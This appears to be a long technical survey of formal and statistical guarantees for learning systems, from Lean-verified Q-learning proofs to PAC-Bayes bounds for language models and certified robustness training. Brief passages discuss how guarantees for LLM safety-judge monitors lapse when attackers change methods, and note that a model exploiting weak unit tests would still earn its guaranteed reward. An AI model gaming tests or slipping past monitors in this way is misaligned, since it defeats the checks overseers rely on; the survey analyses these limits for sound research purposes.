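These methods need the full list of rewards and transition probabilities, so they calculate a policy and don't learn one from data. Shangtong Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved convergence in Lean for two methods that do learn from experience. One of them, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for each state s and action a. After taking action a in state s, receiving the reward r and arriving in state s′, it adds to that entry

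α · (r + γ · maxᵦ q(s′, b) − q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over all actions b that are possible in s′, and α is the step size.

The theorem states that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a fixed policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair without falling into a regular cycle. The step size α at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. The sum of these step sizes is infinite, so the learner can correct any starting table, and the sum of their squares is finite, so random noise dies away. The lower bound of 2/3 on ν comes from the method of proof, not from Q-learning itself.

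A proof of convergence with probability 1 concerns only what happens after infinitely many steps. Unlike a PAC guarantee, it gives no bound on the error after any finite number of steps, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. Zhang expects the same framework to yield rates of convergence without much difficulty. The optimal values are also optimal only for the rewards the designer specified, and the theorem would still hold if those rewards encouraged something harmful.

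The second method, linear temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state. The theorem establishes that the weights converge, but the resulting estimates can differ from the true values if the features are too crude. Neither proof covers Q-learning as people normally use it, where the learner changes its behaviour as it learns, or policy gradient methods, which developers use to train language models with rewards. Zhang expects these cases to require major changes to the framework. The Lean definitions of both methods are mathematical functions on real numbers and cannot run as programs.

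So far, the practical benefit of this work has been more reliable theory. Zhang lists several published convergence proofs with serious errors, including one from a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose authors later admitted that one of its main results was entirely wrong.

### Libraries of learning theory

The most general formal results are not about a particular learner. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) formalises a bound that, like MLCert's, covers every model in a class at once, but also works for infinite classes. It replaces the number of models with a measure of how well the class can fit noise. Each of n inputs is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the class's score is the highest average of output times sign that any of its models achieves. The Rademacher complexity of the class on those inputs is the expected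 score over all random signs.

On two inputs, stumps with outputs +1 and −1 can match three of the four sign patterns perfectly, for a score of 1 each. For the pattern with −1 on the lower input and +1 on the higher one, the best score is 0. The complexity is the average of these four scores, 3/4. With a thousand inputs it drops to about 0.05, because a single threshold cannot closely match most patterns of a thousand random signs. For a class that can match every pattern, the complexity stays at 1 however many inputs there are, so a good fit to the training data is no evidence that the classifier will do well on new data.

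Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, built a much larger Lean library of about 30,000 lines that covers empirical process theory, which studies how far sample averages can stray from the true averages for all functions in a class at once. The theory can be applied to only the models close to the best one, which gives sharper bounds than considering the whole class, as Sonoda and colleagues do. The library includes Dudley's theorem, a standard tool that bounds these deviations by counting how many small balls are needed to cover the class.

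The main application is least-squares regression, where the learner picks the linear function with the smallest total squared error on n noisy observations. The written theorem bounds the average squared distance between this function and the true one, measured at the training inputs, by C₁σ²r/n, where σ is the size of the noise and r is the number of independent directions in the inputs. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), for some positive constants C₁ and C₂. The Lean code doesn't specify a program for the learner, and only requires a linear function that fits the observations at least as well as any other linear function. If a gradient descent program stops slightly short of the minimum, the function it returns does not meet this requirement.

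In the Lean statement that the paper prints, the constants come last: for every n, every set of inputs and every estimator, there exist suitable C₁ and C₂. The constants can therefore depend on everything else, which makes the statement almost empty. For any estimator, even one that ignores the data, a large enough C₁ makes the bound hold with probability above one half, and a small enough C₂ reduces the required probability to below one half. In the well-known result, the same constants work for all cases, and putting them first fixes the statement. Lean's checker accepts both versions because both are true, so only a reader who knows the intended theorem can notice the difference.

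### What AI has changed

Zhang and colleagues planned the proofs for this library, and Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model from late 2025, wrote most of the Lean code. This took about 500 hours of supervised work, or roughly three months full-time for one person. Zhang and colleagues present the project as an example of how well-designed collaboration between people and AI can substantially speed up large formalisations.

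People still had to supply most of the mathematics. The AI proved about 15% of the library's statements alone. It needed a sketch of the proof for about 30% and a full proof in ordinary language for about 40%, and the remaining 15% required a person to step in. One theorem took four rounds of instructions. In the first round, the AI was told to use "a Fatou-type argument". That failed because Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of integrals, requires functions that are never negative, and t·log t is negative between 0 and 1. The textbook sentence had left out the step of shifting the function upwards first.

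Three times, the statement itself was false, and the AI kept trying to rearrange the proof until a person found a counterexample. One false statement used rectangles to bound the area under a curve from above, which works if the curve only falls, but this curve could also rise. A proof assistant rejects any proof of a false statement unless someone adds a false assumption, but it cannot check whether the statement is the one people meant to prove. As AI takes over writing proofs, people therefore spend more of their work reading definitions and theorems.

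How much help AI needs depends heavily on the model. Shangtong Zhang learned Lean from scratch and finished the convergence proofs in three months of part-time work with help from chatbots. In November 2025 Zhang judged that AI could not yet reliably turn written theorems into formal ones. Zhang and colleagues remark that newer models may not need some of the guidance that Opus 4.5 needed. In June 2026 *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* applied a team of AI agents to formalizing the theory of how estimators behave as the amount of data grows without limit.

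Researchers have also begun to publish formal proofs alongside new results. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), which concerns classifiers with more than two labels, comes with about 4,500 lines of Lean proving its main upper bound and the matching lower bound. The formal proof explicitly assumes one result from earlier work and does not cover an extension added later. This work too is about what can be learned, and does not include a program that can be run.

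Making proofs easier to write has so far led to more general theory rather than theorems about more complicated learners. The learners with their own formal guarantees are decision stumps, tables of values and linear functions, and nearly all the guarantees concern low average error or convergence. Proof assistants can also express other properties. For example, Tristan and colleagues proved a fairness property in Lean, the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the majority.

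Tristan and colleagues' model draws the majority's success rate p at random between 0 and 1, then the minority's rate at random between 0.8p and 1. To compare the groups, the proof uses one random number to decide both whether a minority candidate succeeds at the actual rate and whether the same candidate would succeed at the rate 0.8p. Any number that gives success at the lower rate also gives success at the higher one, so the actual rate must be at least 0.8p. The model is a benchmark for a statistical test and does not learn from data, so its fairness follows directly from its definition.

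## Bounds on the error of large trained models

The bound that Bagnall and Stewart proved in Coq is useful for a small digit recogniser but meaningless for a network with a million weights. Researchers have since computed useful bounds for language models with billions of parameters. These bounds still rely on Hoeffding's inequality or closely related inequalities, but the allowance for error now depends on how many bits it takes to describe the trained model, and some training methods produce models with very short descriptions.

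### From one model to a prior over models

For a single model chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality, the starting point of MLCert's bound, means that with probability at least 1 − δ over m independent examples,

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term, which is the allowance for error, is 0.012.

To cover a model that training picks from a class of |H| models, MLCert adds up each model's chance of exceeding the allowance (a union bound). Splitting δ equally among the models raises the allowance to √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)), which is 0.022 for a thousand models.

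The models don't need equal shares of δ. Before seeing the data, we can choose a prior P, which assigns each model h a positive number P(h) so that the numbers add up to at most 1. If model h gets the share δ · P(h), the shares still add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then satisfies

true error ≤ measured error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The theorem holds for any prior, even one that does not reflect anyone's beliefs about which models are likely. But the allowance is small only for models with a high P(h), so a useful prior favours the models that training tends to return.

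Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, treat prompts as the models. They searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, recognise hate speech, and used a language model's probability for each prompt's wording as the prior. Given a short description of the task first, that language model assigned suitable prompts a much higher probability, and the bound on the error rate fell from 0.882 to 0.468. Part of the drop came from a difference in the number of examples; with equal numbers, the bound would have fallen from 0.734. A bound of 0.468 is only slightly better than a coin flip, while the prompt's error on test data was about 0.11.

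For neural networks, the usual prior is based on file size. We fix a file format in advance and let C be the number of bits in a model's file. At most 2ᶜ files have C bits, so we can set P(h) = 2⁻ᶜ/C². These probabilities sum to less than 1 over all files of two or more bits, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The format can refer to anything fixed before the data arrived, such as a random seed or a published base model, so for a fine-tuned model only the changes to the base model count towards C.

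### Why counting parameters fails

A bound is vacuous if it is true but uninformative, such as a limit of more than 100% on an error rate. Many researchers also call a bound vacuous if random guessing would meet it.

Classical bounds give every model in the class the same allowance, which grows with the number of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 64 billion bits. With 456,000 training examples, the allowance for the class of all such models is about 220, or 22,000 percentage points. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 22 billion independent examples.

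Rademacher complexity doesn't give a useful bound on the error of large networks, because these networks can fit even random labels. A bound that allows the same gap between training and test error for every model has to allow a gap large enough for the models that fit random labels.

A prior based on file size gives smaller allowances to models with shorter descriptions. To reproduce 10,000 random yes-or-no labels, a model generally needs a description of about 10,000 bits. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its allowance is about 0.59, so the bound permits an error rate of up to 59% despite the perfect training score. This is consistent with the true rate of 50%. A model that fits the same number of labels with a 100-bit description gets a much smaller allowance, because few models have descriptions that short.

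In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) trained some small language models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions and others on random sequences, then stored the weights at lower and lower precision. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far sooner than the structured ones.

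### The first useful bounds

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. They used the general form of the theorem, called a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior. If small random changes to the weights barely increase the error, Q can be broad, and the divergence is much smaller than ln(1/P(h)) would be for a single network with every weight specified precisely. However, the guarantee applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q.

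The first bounds for language models counted each document as one example. Documents are relatively scarce, so the bounds were non-vacuous only for drastically compressed versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. These versions wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, which gave them 1.2 trillion examples from one dataset. Tokens in a document are not independent, but Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, allows each example to depend on the earlier ones.

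This gave informative bounds for LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, with each weight stored in 2 bits. The model with 70 billion parameters predicts the wrong next token at most 58.3% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound for the version with 7 billion parameters was lower, at 47.5%. At 2 bits per weight, the formula's allowance is about 20 percentage points for the large model and 6 for the small one, and this difference outweighs the large model's lower training error.

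The theorem behind these figures bounds the average error on new next tokens drawn for the same contexts that occur in the dataset. This is a narrower measure than performance on new text. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting these tokens still requires generalisation, because many different tokens can follow most contexts.

*Requential Coding* (2026) describes a shorter code for language models, based on training data that the models generate themselves. For models trained on 2 billion tokens, the resulting bounds improve as the models get larger, in line with their actual test loss. Bounds from coarsely stored weights are competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

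### A theorem for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by letting it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and rewarding correct answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a bound for models trained this way. Suppose there are m independent training problems, the model writes n answers to each, and an answer earns 0 or 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

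true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ),

where C is the number of bits needed to describe h. True accuracy here means the chance that a random answer to a new problem from the same source is correct.

The new difficulty is that a language model picks its tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on h. Zhu and colleagues use a standard trick to separate the randomness from the model. For every token in the vocabulary, they draw a random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and add it to the model's score for that token. They then pick the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. This makes the randomness an input, so the answer is a deterministic function of the problem, the random numbers and h. Tristan and colleagues use the same idea to rewrite random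 programs.

The measured accuracy can then be too high because the training problems are unusually easy for this model or because its answers were lucky. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound weighted by the prior limit each kind of error, with half of δ allotted to each. Sampling more answers per problem reduces the second kind and brings the factor 1 + 1/√n closer to 1.

In that case, with 10,000 problems and δ = 0.05, a description of 100 bits costs

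√( (69.3 + 9.2 + 3.7) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 percentage points of accuracy. A description of a million bits costs about 5.9, which is vacuous. The cost reaches 1 at around 28,800 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, so the change made by fine-tuning has to fit into a very small file.

To achieve this, Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with LoRA, a common method that leaves the base weights fixed and trains a much smaller add-on, called an adaptor. Then they trained a student with a far smaller adaptor, TinyLoRA, which has 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 places. The student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in them. Finally, they rounded each of the student's 3,984 numbers to one of five values.

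The resulting files take up less than a kilobyte. On average, the students are 14,796 times more compressible than their teachers, and they keep 84–97% of the teachers' performance. The table shows the formula's penalty for each domain with δ = 0.05. Each penalty includes 2.2 percentage points because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training problems, with 64 answers to each.

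| Domain | Training problems | Description of the student | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 |

These penalties agree with the reported gaps of 6–11% between the students' accuracy and the bounds. The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 percentage points above the accuracy of the base model, so the bounds show that training improved the model on problems it had not seen.

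The bounds depended on both the small adaptor and the teacher. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adaptors gave vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-parameter model. Training the tiny adaptor by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the bounds by 15% on average. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that such short descriptions would be enough for the much larger models that companies deploy.

The theorem also requires the base model to be fixed before the training problems are drawn. Those problem collections were public before the base model's release in February 2026. If its developers trained on the same problems, the condition fails and the 95% confidence level is no longer proven.

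### Bounds for models that judge safety

Companies use language models as judges to decide whether another model's output is safe enough to show. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound how often such a judge is wrong. They fine-tuned five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of prompts and responses with safety labels. They used the same examples to train a judge and to compute its bound, so they didn't have to set any aside for testing.

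Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, can have a single adjustable number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers and 2 bits per number, that makes 64 bits. Such numbers are usually stored with a 16-bit scale factor for each layer, which adds 512 bits. LoRA-GT uses one scale factor for all layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

Lamb and colleagues computed bounds, which hold with 95% probability, for the error rate and for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label. LoRA-GT had the best bound in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and measure, and ordinary LoRA's bounds were all vacuous. The table gives the error rates across the five judges.

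| Dataset | Training examples | Bound, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% | 9–11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% | 8–12% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% | 11–12% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% | 14–15% |

With 300,000 examples, the bounds are within two percentage points of the test error for all five judges. With 792 examples, they are still below the error rate of guessing, which is unusual for so little data. The size of the judge affects the bound less than the length of the adaptor's description does.

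However, the judges with the best bounds make more errors than judges trained with ordinary LoRA. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, and on BeaverTails it is between 2 and 7 percentage points. On Aegis, the smaller Llama Guard model misclassified 28% of the test examples with LoRA-GT and 12% with ordinary LoRA. On Egida, LoRA-GT raised most judges' error rates by more than half.

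A separate test set can give a tighter error bound for the better judge. Egida has 196 test examples, and the smallest judge with ordinary LoRA misclassified 8.7% of them. Even with a union bound over a dozen variants of that judge, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error to about 21%, while the bound for the corresponding LoRA-GT judge is 37%. In Lamb and colleagues' own comparison, bounds from held-out examples became tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds once about 10% of the training data was set aside for the two small datasets, and 1% for Aegis. Their method has a clear advantage only when labelled examples are so scarce that training needs nearly all of them.

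### How much these bounds depend on training

Like MLCert's machine-checked bound, the bounds for language models hold for every model in the class at once, regardless of how training picks one. This lets Zhu and colleagues use a teacher of any complexity, because only the student's description enters the formula.

The bounds provide almost no information about the training procedure. To calculate a bound, someone has to train the model, measure its accuracy and file size, and repeat this after every retraining. If the next run produced a model that failed on 90% of the problems, the theorem would still be true, but it would guarantee very little about that model.

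Part of the guarantee holds before training begins. Every student in Zhu and colleagues' pipeline consists of 3,984 numbers with five possible values, so a code with three bits per number can describe any of them in 12,036 bits. For the mathematics problems, this means that, with 95% probability over the choice of problems, no student's accuracy on new problems is more than about 11 percentage points below its accuracy on the training problems. The bound covers every run, but it is a property of the hypothesis class rather than of the training procedure. No theorem shows that training will reach a high accuracy on the training problems.

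### Stability, a property of the learner itself

Another way to bound the error starts from how the learner responds to its data. Take a dataset S of n examples and replace one example with another from the same source. Suppose that this never changes the trained model's expected loss on any input by more than ε, where the expectation is over the random choices in training. Then

expected loss on new data − expected loss on the training data ≤ ε.

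The proof compares a model trained on S, which contains the example z, with a model trained on S after z is replaced by a different example. The second model was not trained on z, so its loss on z is a fair sample of its loss on new data. The first model's loss on z is part of its training loss. By assumption, the two models' losses on z differ by at most ε, and averaging over all n examples gives the result.

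A learner that memorises its examples in a lookup table fails this test, because removing z from the examples can change its answer for z from right to wrong. The definition does not mention parameter count or description length. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the definition favours no particular form of hypothesis.

For some learners, ε has an explicit formula. Consider stochastic gradient descent, here with a single random training example at each step. Assume that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, that its slope never exceeds L, and that the slope changes gradually enough for the chosen step sizes. Then, as *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) sets out,

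ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T),

where ηₜ is the size of step t and T is the number of steps.

The formula comes from comparing two runs of the algorithm, with the same random choices, on datasets that differ in one example. At each step, the algorithm has a 1/n chance of picking the differing example, which increases the distance between the two sets of parameters by at most 2Lηₜ. When both runs use the same example, convexity ensures that the step doesn't increase this distance. Adding up the expected increases and multiplying by L, to convert distance into a difference in loss, gives the formula. With L = 1, 10,000 examples and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, ε is at most 0.002.

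This guarantee is about the procedure, and anyone can calculate it before training. It depends on the algorithm, the step sizes and the number of steps. It limits the average gap over datasets and runs, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version that holds with high probability. Differential privacy is a stricter requirement of the same kind, which limits how much one person's data can affect the distribution of results.

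The formula does not cover neural networks in general, because their loss is not convex. Two training runs that start very close together can end at different minima, so changing a single example might have a large effect. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains that calculating ε directly would require searching all neighbouring pairs of datasets and all test inputs, which is usually intractable for deep networks. Even with a convex loss, the effect of changing an example depends on details of the algorithm. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), the instability of one popular accelerated form of gradient descent can grow exponentially with the number of steps, although researchers have recently obtained good results for some neural networks.

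Researchers have also tried to measure how much information about the dataset ends up in the trained model. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports that no usable bound on this quantity is known for the optimisers people use on deep networks. Stability bounds avoid this quantity, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) points out that they too are typically vacuous for modern networks. The bounds that give useful numbers for large language models are therefore the ones that ignore how training works.

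### Average error, one source, a compressed model

All the bounds for language models concern an average. Egida's responses come from ten different models. If each had written a tenth of them, an average error of 17% would be compatible with the judge misclassifying every response from one model. Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose Zhu and colleagues' mathematics student had answered every training problem correctly. Even the sharper inequality that Lamb and colleagues use would then allow an error rate of about 1.2% on new problems, because the description is 7,726 bits long. That bound is far too loose to rule out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

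Like the convergence proof for Q-learning, the guarantee concerns only the rewards the developers chose. For programming problems, Zhu and colleagues reward programs that pass the supplied unit tests. If a model learned to exploit a weakness in such tests, the theorem would correctly guarantee high rewards on new problems too.

The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the training data. For a judge, that means the same mix of prompts and the same monitored model, with the same settings and system prompt. The source may include attempts to trick the judge, as Egida does, but the guarantee no longer holds if attackers change their methods or the company updates the monitored model. When the source changes, Lamb and colleagues recommend recomputing the bound on labelled data from the new source. Zhu and colleagues tested their students this way on each other's domains,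 and in nine of the twelve combinations the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's. Because those students were fixed before the new data arrived, this amounts to an ordinary test.

Finally, the guarantee covers the compressed model. The bounds from Zhu and colleagues and from Lamb and colleagues therefore apply to the deployed model if users deploy the compressed version. But the LLaMA 2 bounds hold for versions with 2-bit weights, and Than and Phan warn that a tight bound for a modified network need not carry over to the original. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) adds a term for the difference in loss between a simplified model and the original, estimated from data. A simple version for error rates uses how often the two models disagree. If they give different answers on at most 3% of inputs, the original's error rate is at most 3 percentage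 points higher. Checking this requires fresh inputs but no labels, so it is easier than testing the original model directly.

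## Training networks so that they can be certified

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice often cause errors even in classifiers with a low average error. Certified training aims to produce networks for which a verifier can prove that no such change causes an error.

Certified training starts from the robust objective, which is the largest loss over slightly altered copies of each example. Most work lets each pixel value change by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 2/255, each red, green and blue value can move up or down by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

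Finding that largest loss exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so training programs approximate it. Adversarial training repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the result. Because this attack can miss the worst image, the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. Certified training was designed to use a proved upper bound instead.

The two kinds of training give very different results when a verifier checks the network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared training methods on several datasets, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, an adversarially trained network classified 72.4% of the test images correctly under strong attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images when given 1,000 seconds for each.

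### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses all the altered copies of an input in a box and pushes the box through the network one layer at a time. Each quantity has a centre c and a radius r, so it lies between c − r and c + r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the old lower and upper limits gives the new ones.

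For example, a network might take two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, each of which may change by up to 0.1. It computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), then gives the correct class, A, the score h₂ and class B the score 2h₁. Before the ReLUs, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ have centres 0.5 and 1.5 and radius 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 1.3 and 1.7. A's score is therefore at least 1.3 and B's is at most 1.4. The guaranteed margin of A over B is −0.1, so IBP fails to prove that the answer stays A.

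The answer does stay A throughout the box, because the margin there equals 3x₂ − x₁, which never falls below 0.1. IBP fails to prove this because it doesn't account for both scores depending on the same inputs. For the same reason, it bounds ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) between −1 and 1 when x lies in that range, even though the difference is always 0.

IBP training puts the guaranteed margin into the usual loss, which for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In the example, the loss is 0.47 on the unaltered input and 0.64 on the worst input in the box, and the IBP loss is 0.74. Gradient descent can reduce the IBP loss like any other, because the limits are simple formulas in the weights. If it lowers B's weight from 2 to 1.5, the guaranteed margin rises to 0.25 and the proof succeeds. Computing both limits about doubles the time each training step takes.

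These intervals contain the outputs of one set of weights over many inputs. Certified training doesn't compute intervals that contain all the weights training could reach.

### Why the best training losses are not bounds

*Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) reported the first informative certificates for CIFAR-10. The method trains a second network to supply the multipliers in a formula that bounds the classifier's worst case. Any multipliers give a valid bound, so poor ones can only loosen it. At ε = 0.03, the classifier was right on 48.6% of the test images, and a verifier proved that it stayed right on at least 26.7%. The second network made little difference, since the proofs covered only 1.4 percentage points fewer images when it always returned zeros, which amounts to plain interval bounds, than with the best design.

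Later methods kept the intervals, even though tighter bounds were available. For example, CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN's straight lines for the final output. Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier work. Tighter bounds can make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder for gradient descent to reduce. Training with IBP also pushes the weights towards values for which the intervals are nearly exact.

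That second effect restricts the network severely, at the expense of accuracy, so newer methods apply IBP more sparingly. SABR first runs an attack, then applies IBP to a smaller box around the altered image that the attack found. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues got the best results with a box of one tenth the training radius. MTL-IBP adds two losses together:

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

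For the same task they set α to 0.01, so the IBP loss had a weight of only 1%.

Neither method optimises a sound upper limit on the worst-case loss. SABR's small box leaves out most of the permitted changes, and MTL-IBP's mixture can be too low when the attack misses the worst image. If the attack in the example above reached a loss of 0.60, the mixture with α = 0.01 would be about 0.60, below the true worst case of 0.64.

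The certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier issues them after training. A sound but loose loss penalises the network for loose bounds that a better verifier could tighten later with branch and bound. Mao and colleagues measured how much the full verifier adds to plain intervals on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For their IBP-trained network, plain intervals certified 54.2% of the test images and the full verifier certified 56.0%. For the MTL-IBP network, plain intervals certified 0.6% and the full verifier 64.4%.

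### Accuracy in the 2026 evaluations

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the answer. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) measured both for four methods after an automatic search for good settings. Melis and colleagues did the same for their own method, AD-CERT, which resembles MTL-IBP, except that its adversarial part trains the network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher. Both groups used the same type of seven-layer network and the verifier α,β-CROWN. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and slightly larger images than CIFAR-10.

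| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255: natural / certified | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: natural / certified | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

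With ordinary training, the same type of network reaches 91.3% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on TinyImageNet. Certified training therefore lowers natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 11 percentage points at the smaller ε and 36 at the larger one. At 8/255, the newest methods certify hardly more images than well-tuned IBP, whose basic form dates from 2018.

The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because Kaulen and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they used separate images to choose the settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all four methods did worse on the test images.

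### Each certificate covers one network and one input

Certified training makes it more likely that a verifier can later prove a property of the trained network. That proof covers only the one network, usually on a single test image and the small box around it. Certified training proves nothing about all runs of the training procedure, and no theorem rules out that the next run will produce a network that fails the verifier on every image. This holds even when the training loss is a sound bound, because the bound applies only to the current weights and the training images.

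In practice, repeated training runs give similar certified accuracy. Over three seeds, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 averaged 64.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. However, networks with similar certified accuracy can be certified as robust on different images. When Mao and colleagues compared networks from six training methods, 43% of the test images had a certificate from all six networks, 24% from none, and the remaining third from only some.

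A network retrained with a different random seed has to be certified again, which can take longer than the training. On one graphics processor, Mao and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train the MTL-IBP network and 75 hours to certify it on the test images.

The certificates don't cover the images a network is given in use either. A user could run the verifier on each new image, but each run may take minutes, and without the correct label the verifier can only show that the answer is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to give the same wrong answer for nearby images.

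The share of certified test images can still be used to estimate the share among new images from the same source. If nobody had used the 10,000 test images to choose settings, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the share among new images is at most 1.2 percentage points below the test share.

The box also leaves out many harmless-looking changes. Brightening a whole photograph by ten steps takes every pixel outside even the larger box. On handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found that certified training improved accuracy under most of 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, but not under changes in brightness.

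### Output layers that cannot leave an allowed region

For some properties, the architecture can make a violation impossible. ConstraintNet, by Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, takes a description s of an allowed region along with each input x. Its guarantee is

for every θ, every s and every x, the output f_θ(x, s) lies in the region C(s).

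Because the statement covers every θ, it holds after any training run.

One of their examples is a cruise control that follows the car ahead. The allowed region is a range of accelerations, say from −3 to 1 metre per second squared. An ordinary network produces two unrestricted numbers, softmax turns them into positive weights p and 1 − p, and the last layer returns

p · (−3) + (1 − p) · 1.

With equal weights the output is −1, and with p = 1/4 it is 0. A weighted average of two numbers always lies between them, which completes the proof. The same construction works for any region with a finite number of corners and no dents. The network produces one number per corner, and the output is the weighted average of the corners. Training works as usual, because the last layer has no adjustable parameters and passes gradients through.

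The guarantee that the output lies in the region ensures safety only if the region itself is safe. A separate calculation sets the upper limit on acceleration at the largest value from which the car could still brake in time, assuming that the car ahead keeps its present acceleration. If that car suddenly brakes harder, the output still lies in the region, but the region may no longer be safe.

A wrong region can even force the network to make an error. In another example, the network marks the eyes and nose in a photograph of a face, and the region requires the eyes to be above the nose. If the photograph is upside down, the guarantee prevents the network from giving the correct answer.

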